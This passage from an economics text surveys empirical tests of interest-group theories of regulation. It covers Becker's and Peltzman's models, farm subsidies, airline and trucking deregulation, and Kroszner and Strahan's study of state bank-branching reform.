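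Gardner's test concerns how protection varies between products. A more direct test is whether a government could have helped one group without hurting another. If it could, the prediction of efficient redistribution fails, because some groups should have supported the change and nobody had a reason to oppose it. Micha Gisser argued in 1993 that American crop policy passed this test. The government guaranteed farmers a target price but required them to leave some land idle, and Gisser calculated that this wasted less than the target price alone would have.

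Bullock and Salhofer, in *Is government efficient?*, objected that the hypothesis requires a policy that no available alternative can improve on, not just one that beats a single alternative. They used Gisser's model to search all combinations of target price and idle land. For corn, the land requirement had indeed saved $877 million. But a target price about 6 percent higher, with a fifth less land in use, would have saved another $362 million without costing farmers anything. Over five crops, the avoidable loss was $1,514 million, or about 21 cents for every dollar farmers gained. Only the policy for feed grains came close to the best combination. A related calculation in *Measuring Social Costs of Inefficient Combination of Policy Instruments* (1995) put the loss at $1.7 billion to $1.9 billion, though Bullock and Salhofer offered it as an illustration of their method.

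These figures depend on which groups are counted. The calculation includes farmers, consumers and taxpayers, but leaves out firms that sell seed and fertilizer or trade in grain, which would be hurt if more land were idled. Bullock and Salhofer mention an earlier study that judged American wheat policy consistent with Becker's theory as long as such firms were included. That may well be right, but if economists can add a group whenever a policy looks wasteful, the theory is open to Posner's complaint that it is too spongy to be refuted by evidence.

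The figures also depend on uncertain estimates of supply and demand. Bullock (1995), in *Are Government Transfers Efficient?*, therefore designed a statistical test to find the policies that no alternative can improve on. It allows for errors in the estimates by using a bootstrap, which repeats a calculation on many resampled versions of the data. Bullock and Garcia (1999), in *Testing the Efficient Redistribution Hypothesis*, applied the test to Japanese beef policy in 1990 and 1991. They started from the assumption that the policy was inefficient and could not rule it out at the usual 5 percent level in either year, although they could at 7 percent for 1991. This is weak evidence in either direction, because imprecise data would also fail to rule out inefficiency.

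### Why a group might prefer a wasteful method

Becker acknowledged a gap in the argument. In *Public policies, pressure groups, and dead weight costs* (1985), he wrote that a satisfactory account must consider "whether the influence function itself depends on the methods used." If a wasteful method gives a group more influence, the group may choose it over a less wasteful one.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *Inefficient Redistribution*, built a theory on this possibility. They assumed that a government cannot bind its successors and that a group's power grows with its size, at least up to a point. An example with invented numbers shows the consequence. A country has 1,000 people, 100 of them farmers. Farmers can obtain $1,100 a year as long as they make up at least a tenth of the population. Ten newcomers arrive and must choose an occupation for two years. Each would produce $8 more a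 year in a factory than on a farm.

If the government pays only the existing farmers, each gets $11. The newcomers go to the factories, the farmers' share of the population drops just below a tenth, and the payments stop in the second year. If the government instead subsidizes anyone who farms, the newcomers become farmers, and each of the 110 farmers gets $10 in both years. The existing farmers prefer $20 to $11, so they choose the subsidy, although it keeps ten people in the wrong job and wastes $160 of output.

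In Becker's model, an industry whose workers and equipment have no other use should do well politically, because a subsidy to it wastes little. Acemoglu and Robinson, by contrast, expected wasteful methods to be more common where people can easily leave an industry, since the group has to give them a reason to stay. They thought the heavy trade protection of consumer goods industries such as textiles fitted this prediction, and that the use of the most distorting transfers in declining industries also fitted their theory.

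Their assumption that larger groups have more power is less well supported. They pointed out that French and German farmers, who had more votes than British farmers, obtained tariffs in the 1880s while the British did not. But they conceded that causation could run the other way, and Gardner found no clear effect of group size among American crops.

Waste also has simpler explanations. Acemoglu and Robinson discuss the idea that politicians use a price subsidy because it can look like a remedy for a market failure, whereas a direct payment to farmers plainly favours them. Wasteful methods may also last longer. In the United States, congressional appropriations expire after two years, but a tariff lasts until Congress repeals it.

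### Efficient taxes and bigger government

Taxpayers may also have a reason to prefer an inefficient tax. Suppose a tax reform in the invented contest cuts the taxpayers' cost of each dollar transferred from $1.20 to $1.05. They now have less to gain from resisting, so they cut their political spending from $28.8 million to $25.8 million, and the transfer grows from $40 million to $43.2 million. In this example the reform still leaves them better off. But Becker and Mulligan (2003) showed in *Deadweight Costs and the Size of Government* that the transfer can grow so much that taxpayers would have been better off with the less efficient tax.

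Becker and Mulligan tested the link between taxes and spending in a broad sample of countries for 1973–90. Countries that relied on broad taxes with fairly flat rates tended to have larger governments. To check whether this was simply because governments that want to spend more adopt better taxes, they looked at cases where spending or revenue had changed for outside reasons, such as wars and oil shocks. They concluded that spending had not shaped the tax systems. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *More Efficient Tax Systems Lead to Bigger Government* (1999), gives the example of the American payroll tax, which started at 2 percent in the 1930s and had reached about 15 percent after 21 increases.

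The result complicates Becker's earlier claim that policies which raise efficiency have a political advantage. Taxpayers may oppose a more efficient tax if they expect it to fund more spending, even though it would waste less at the current level of spending. Acemoglu and Robinson doubted that this strategy could work, because it requires that politicians can fix the form of a tax but not its amount, and the United States often changes its mix of taxes.

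Becker and Mulligan's chapter in Hall and Khoo's volume extends the comparison to regulation. On their rough measures, American federal regulation grew between 1890 and 1990, but more slowly than taxes. They attributed the long-run growth of both mainly to the rising political power of subsidized groups, especially the elderly, and thought that more efficient tax collection might have helped spending grow faster than regulation. This account did not fit the 1980s, when regulation grew more slowly and by some measures declined while taxes kept rising, and they found no single theory that could explain both trends.

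## What the models predict for regulated industries, and how the predictions fared

Totals for a whole economy don't show the large differences between industries. Peltzman's model is more specific and predicts which industries a government will regulate and which customers will get low prices. Economists had built the theory to explain the kind of regulation that Congress began to remove in the late 1970s, so they also had to ask why regulation ends.

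### Where regulation appears

In Peltzman's model, a politician gains support by moving an industry's price to a point between the competitive and monopoly levels. The gain is largest where the price starts far from that point. In the earlier illustration without a fixed cost, support was greatest at a price of $4. Moving the price there adds 0.72 units of support if firms were charging $2.50, close to the competitive price, and 0.52 units if a monopolist was charging $6. If a few large firms had settled on $4.50, the move adds only 0.04 units. The model therefore predicts that politicians will mainly regulate natural monopolies and highly competitive industries.

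Pure capture implies that only competitive industries will have their prices regulated. A monopolist already charges the price that maximizes its profit, so it gains nothing from a commission that sets prices, though it may want the state to keep rivals out.

Peltzman gave examples of regulated industries at both ends of the range from monopoly to competition. Railroads, utilities and telephone companies were supposedly natural monopolies, while trucking, airlines, taxicabs, barbers and farming looked competitive. But he admitted that the model does not explain why the government had been so slow to regulate a wide range of competitive shops and manufacturers, which is a large exception. Becker's argument about waste may explain it, since raising prices in a competitive industry creates deadweight cost and so provokes resistance. But that argument makes it harder to explain why trucking and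 airlines were regulated.

Peltzman's model implies that a competitive industry is a better target for regulation when supply and demand respond weakly to price. Farming fits this prediction, but he called the cartels in airlines, trucking, railroads and taxicabs "obviously troublesome" for it, because their costs per unit stay constant or fall as output grows.

Peltzman also expected new regulation in fast-growing industries, where there is more surplus to hand out. He listed electricity and telephones in the early twentieth century, trucking and airlines in the 1930s and 1940s, natural gas in the 1950s, and cars and drugs in the 1960s. The list gives the prediction some support, but it leaves out growing industries that escaped regulation, and he acknowledged that the idea needed a systematic test.

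The public-interest view does better here than its critics might expect, since it explains why natural monopolies are regulated. Peltzman suggested in 1989 that its "apparent success as an entry theory" was probably why it still appealed to economists (quoted in Moot, *Economic Theories of Regulation and Electricity Restructuring*). However, in *Economic Regulation*, Joskow, Noll and colleagues (1994) thought price controls on trucking, buses, airlines or natural gas wells were hard to justify on efficiency grounds. They added that almost every real market is imperfect, so an economist can find a market failure to excuse nearly any regulation.

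### Who pays for the costly customers

Posner had explained cross-subsidies mainly by the political strength of the customers who received them. In Peltzman's model, a regulator who wants to minimize opposition will spread an unusual cost over everybody, so village bus passengers can receive a subsidy even if they aren't powerful.

Suppose the customers in the illustration form two equal groups, each buying 10 − *p* units and carrying half the political weight on consumers. While each unit costs $2 to supply, both groups pay $4. If the cost of serving the second group rises to $4 a unit, the regulator raises that group's price to about $5.10 and the first group's to about $4.35. Under competition or monopoly, the first group's price would not change, because nothing about that group has changed. Under regulation, the first group helps to pay for the second, though the two have equal influence.

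Peltzman thought this explained why regulators so often average prices across different kinds of customers, for example by charging country and city households similar rates for electricity. Decades later, Moot found that state and federal electricity regulators tended to do the same when setting rates. Under pure capture, firms would instead charge each group whatever price earned them the most.

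Peltzman tested the prediction on airline fares, using the economist Theodore Keeler's estimates of cost for 29 routes in 1968. Much of the cost of a flight is the same whatever its length, so the cost per mile falls with distance. If the Civil Aeronautics Board was spreading costs, passengers on long routes should have paid more relative to cost than passengers on short ones. But a profit-seeking airline would also charge this way, because cars and trains compete with it over short distances. Other research suggested that this competition mattered little beyond about 600 miles. Under pure capture, the ratio of fare to marginal cost should therefore rise with distance up to about 600 miles and then level off, whereas in Peltzman's model it should keep rising.

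The ratio kept rising with distance. The coefficient on distance was 0.17 both below and above 600 miles, so doubling the length of a route raised the ratio by about an eighth. Peltzman calculated that the Board was spreading about two-thirds of the savings from longer flights among all fares. He rightly considered this strong support for his model over simple profit maximization. It is weaker evidence about the Board's motive, since officials who liked simple mileage formulas might have set similar fares without thinking about votes.

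By 1974 the pattern had disappeared. Costs per mile still fell with distance, but both coefficients were now about −0.01. The Board had decided that fares should follow costs. Between 1968 and 1975 it let fares on the longest flights in the sample rise by less than 30 percent, while those on the shortest more than doubled. Peltzman wrote that the Board was sacrificing political support "to the ghost of Pareto", the economist associated with efficiency. He did not claim that his model could explain this choice, but he suggested that it might help explain why Congress and the president were by then trying to reduce the Board's powers.

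The evidence from railroads is equally mixed. The Interstate Commerce Commission kept some short-haul freight rates below marginal cost, as the model predicts. The model also implies that the commission should have spread the burden of these rates among the railroads, which it could have done through its control over how they divided the revenue from joint shipments. Instead, railroads that specialized in short hauls went bankrupt while long-haul lines did much better.

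### Why regulation ends

If regulation exists because some group profits from it, it should end when that group stops profiting. In the taxi town, each firm gained $5,000 a year, enough to pay for the $4,000 campaign alone. If the firms then compete for riders by buying better cars until a ride costs $14 to provide, each firm's gain falls to $1,000, and no firm would pay for the campaign alone. In Becker's model, a rise in deadweight cost has a similar effect because it shrinks the transfer. The public-interest view instead predicts deregulation when the original market failure disappears.

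In *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation* (1989), Peltzman compared these explanations across several industries. The table follows Baily's account in *Summary of the Papers* (1989).

| Industry | What had changed | Peltzman's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads | Trucks took traffic, and regulation became unprofitable by the early 1970s | Fits the economic theory |
| Airlines | Competition in service used up the rent | Fits |
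| Stockbroking | Large investors traded away from the exchange, and brokers spent money competing for them | Fits |
| Banking | Savers left for unregulated funds that paid higher interest | Fits |
| Oil | A jump in world prices upset the division between producers and consumers | Fits |
| Long-distance telephones | Microwave links made competition possible | Fits the public-interest view better |
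| Trucking | Little, and union workers' gains were still growing | Fits neither |

Until the late 1960s, regulation was worth about 10 percent of revenue to airlines and their employees. The airlines could not compete on fares, so they competed by adding flights, and the share of seats they filled fell from 63 percent in the 1950s to 48 percent by the early 1970s. Peltzman argued that by 1978, when Congress deregulated the industry, the airlines had no gains from regulation left to protect.

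The oil case supports Peltzman's model rather than Stigler's. Before the 1970s, quotas had protected American producers. When OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries, pushed up world prices, the government capped domestic prices and later taxed the windfall. Producers still came out ahead, but they had to share a gain that a captured regulator would have let them keep in full.

Trucking is the theory's clearest failure. Researchers estimated that unionized workers earned a premium of more than 30 percent, and the premium was rising when Congress deregulated the industry. The trucking companies were doing less well, but Peltzman did not think this was enough to reconcile the case with the theory. The public-interest view explains trucking no better, since there had never been much sign of a market failure in the industry.

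Michael Levine and Roger Noll, who discussed the paper, disputed some of the cases Peltzman counted as successes. They pointed out that the railroads had lost money for years before deregulation, so losses alone cannot explain its timing. They also argued that the gains from regulation in airlines and telecommunications had been rising, not falling. If they are right about airlines, one of Peltzman's best cases counts against the theory, as trucking does. Noll also complained that Peltzman had left out rival political theories, especially work on voting.

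Peltzman's treatment of workers adds to the doubt. He counted the union's gains as a reason for trucking regulation to survive, but in airlines he treated the companies' losses as decisive, even though he acknowledged that the unions might still have been gaining. The theory has no rule for whose rents matter, so it can fit too many outcomes.

Peltzman's own experience also complicates the story. In a ProMarket essay published fifty years after Stigler's article, he recalled serving in 1970–71 on a White House committee that was considering more competition in rail and trucking. The largest railroad, the Penn Central, had just filed for bankruptcy. Yet neither the railroads nor the shippers, who stood to gain from competition, lobbied actively for change, while truckers and their union, the Teamsters, lobbied hard against it. The Republican leader in the House of Representatives told the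 committee that most members had truckers and a Teamsters branch in their districts, and the plan went no further.

That leader was Gerald Ford. As president in 1975, he made the same reform his economic advisers' highest priority, and within five years Congress had enacted everything on the committee's old list. Peltzman attributes the change to inflation, which had made falling prices in a major industry politically valuable, and to the billions of dollars Congress was spending to cover the losses of the nationalized Penn Central. This is plausible, but it gives the federal budget and the general state of the economy a larger role than either model does.

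Other writers emphasize ideas. According to McDonnell's *What caused airline deregulation*, the political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk held that politicians used public hearings to expose captured agencies, with help from economists' research and reform-minded officials such as Alfred Kahn, who headed the Civil Aeronautics Board. Joskow and colleagues agreed that history would have been different if the research had been more favorable to regulation. But they noted that studies critical of airline and surface freight regulation had appeared more than fifteen years before significant deregulation, so ideas alone cannot explain the timing either.

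Electricity provided a later test. In 1994, California's regulators announced that they would open power generation to competition, and twenty-four states passed laws letting customers choose their supplier. New generators had reduced what utilities could expect to earn from building plants, which fits Peltzman's account. But most utilities at first opposed the change, because their existing plants were worth far less in a competitive market than the amount regulators allowed them to recover. After California's blackouts and price spikes in 2000–01, no more states passed such laws, and eight delayed, suspended or repealed theirs, even though new generators could still enter the market easily and the utilities by then supported the reform.

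Moot thinks this happened because voters had become unusually well informed. In the 1990s, voters could easily see that regulated rates were far above market prices, and politicians could promise an immediate cut. By 2001 the gap had mostly closed, and California's electricity crisis was widely known. Learning about the issue, which Stigler thought rarely worth a voter's time, took little effort in this case, and politicians paid attention to consumers.

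### Bank branches, state by state

Most of these industries were deregulated only once, by national decision, so economists cannot compare places that acted early with places that acted late. They can make that comparison for bank branching. Before the 1970s, most American states restricted branches within their borders and some banned them altogether, which protected small local banks from larger, more efficient ones. The states then lifted the restrictions one by one over about two decades.

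Kroszner and Strahan (1999), in *What Drives Deregulation?*, examined 39 states that still had restrictions in 1970. They used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a state deregulates in a given year if it has not already done so. If 30 states still restrict branching and three of them stop during the year, the hazard rate for that year is 10 percent. The model is

h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

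Here h₀(t) is a baseline chance that changes over time in the same way for every state. Each *x* is a characteristic of the state in that year, and each β measures how much that characteristic speeds or slows deregulation. The model also includes states that never deregulated, counting every year in which they could have done so but did not.

Some of the characteristics distinguish the theories well. Small banks lose from branching, so an interest-group theory predicts that states where they hold a larger share of banking assets will deregulate later. If state governments are concerned with efficiency, those states should deregulate earlier, because more of their banking is inefficient. Insurance companies matter where banks may sell insurance, because a bank with a network of branches would be a strong competitor. The table shows the effect of raising each characteristic by one standard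 deviation, a typical difference between observations.

| Characteristic | Deregulation comes | Interest groups predict | Public interest predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small banks' share of assets | 4.7 years later | Later | Earlier |
| Small banks' financial strength relative to large banks | 2.4 years later | Later | Later |
| Size of insurance industry, where banks may sell insurance | 3.5 years later | Later | Earlier |
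| Small firms' share of all firms | 3 years earlier | Earlier | Earlier |

Small firms depend on banks for credit and gain from competition between them, so both theories predict the last result. The results for small banks and insurers are stronger evidence for the interest-group theory, because they could have contradicted it and did not. High interest rates on loans, which should have prompted a public-spirited government to act sooner, had no clear effect. A one-standard-deviation increase in Democratic control of state government delayed deregulation by about two years.

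The finding on small banks held up in every version of the model. The insurance finding was weaker and lost statistical significance once Kroszner and Strahan allowed for differences between regions. They also checked whether the groups had judged their interests correctly, and found that after deregulation small banks did lose market share and borrowers did pay lower interest rates.

In 1991 the House of Representatives voted 210 to 208 for an amendment to allow banks to branch across state lines. A one-standard-deviation increase in small banks' share of a state's banking assets lowered the chance that a member voted for it by about 17 percentage points.

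Pure capture theory explains little of this because the industry was divided. Large banks wanted the restrictions removed and small banks wanted them kept, so no policy could satisfy the whole industry. A theory in which several groups compete, such as Becker's, fits this case much better.

Kroszner and Strahan explain why some states deregulated before others more convincingly than they explain why deregulation began in the 1970s. To explain the start, they point to cash machines, money market funds and statistical credit scoring, which all made a local bank's protected territory less valuable. They concede that a general turn against regulation could have produced the same rising trend across all states.

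### Rules that industries did not want

While Congress was removing controls on prices and entry, it kept newer regulations on pollution, safety and consumer protection. The Clean Air Act of 1970 came first, and within five years Congress had also passed laws on workplace safety, water quality, dangerous products and pensions. Joskow and colleagues compared the expansion to the New Deal. The blog Conversable Economist quotes Peltzman's later judgement that this regulation was "invariably resisted" by the industries concerned.

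The pure capture theory predicts that the regulated industries would have welcomed clean-air regulation. Peltzman's and Becker's models are more flexible because both allow the public to win. But the people who gain from cleaner air are a huge, scattered group, the kind that Olson and Stigler expected to lose. Neither model explains why such groups began to win around 1970.

Peltzman answered in the ProMarket essay by separating the creation of an agency from its later work. Firms often oppose a new agency because they have spent years learning to deal with existing institutions, and a major change makes that knowledge worthless. The same reasoning applies to deregulation, which he now said had met significant resistance from industries such as transport and stockbroking. This is hard to reconcile with his simpler 1989 account, in which the regulation of stockbrokers ended because it no longer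 served them. He conceded that economists still have no good theory of when regulation begins and ends.

Peltzman (2017) argued that once an agency exists, the industry it regulates will play a prominent part in what the agency does. Other groups can also have influence, but they have to organize and apply pressure. He gave pharmaceuticals and financial services as examples of industries that did not seek regulation but helped shape its results.

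Conversable Economist reports two of his cases. Large companies can more easily afford the expense of proving to the Food and Drug Administration that new drugs are safe and effective. After the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 tightened the rules for banks, many smaller banks closed or were sold. Fixed costs explain part of this pattern. A rule that costs every firm $1 million a year takes 1 percent of revenue from a firm with sales of $100 million and 10 percent from a firm with sales of $10 million. Such a rule would favor large firms even if they had no influence on it. To show that they shaped it, an economist would need evidence of what they asked the agency for and what the agency changed as a result.
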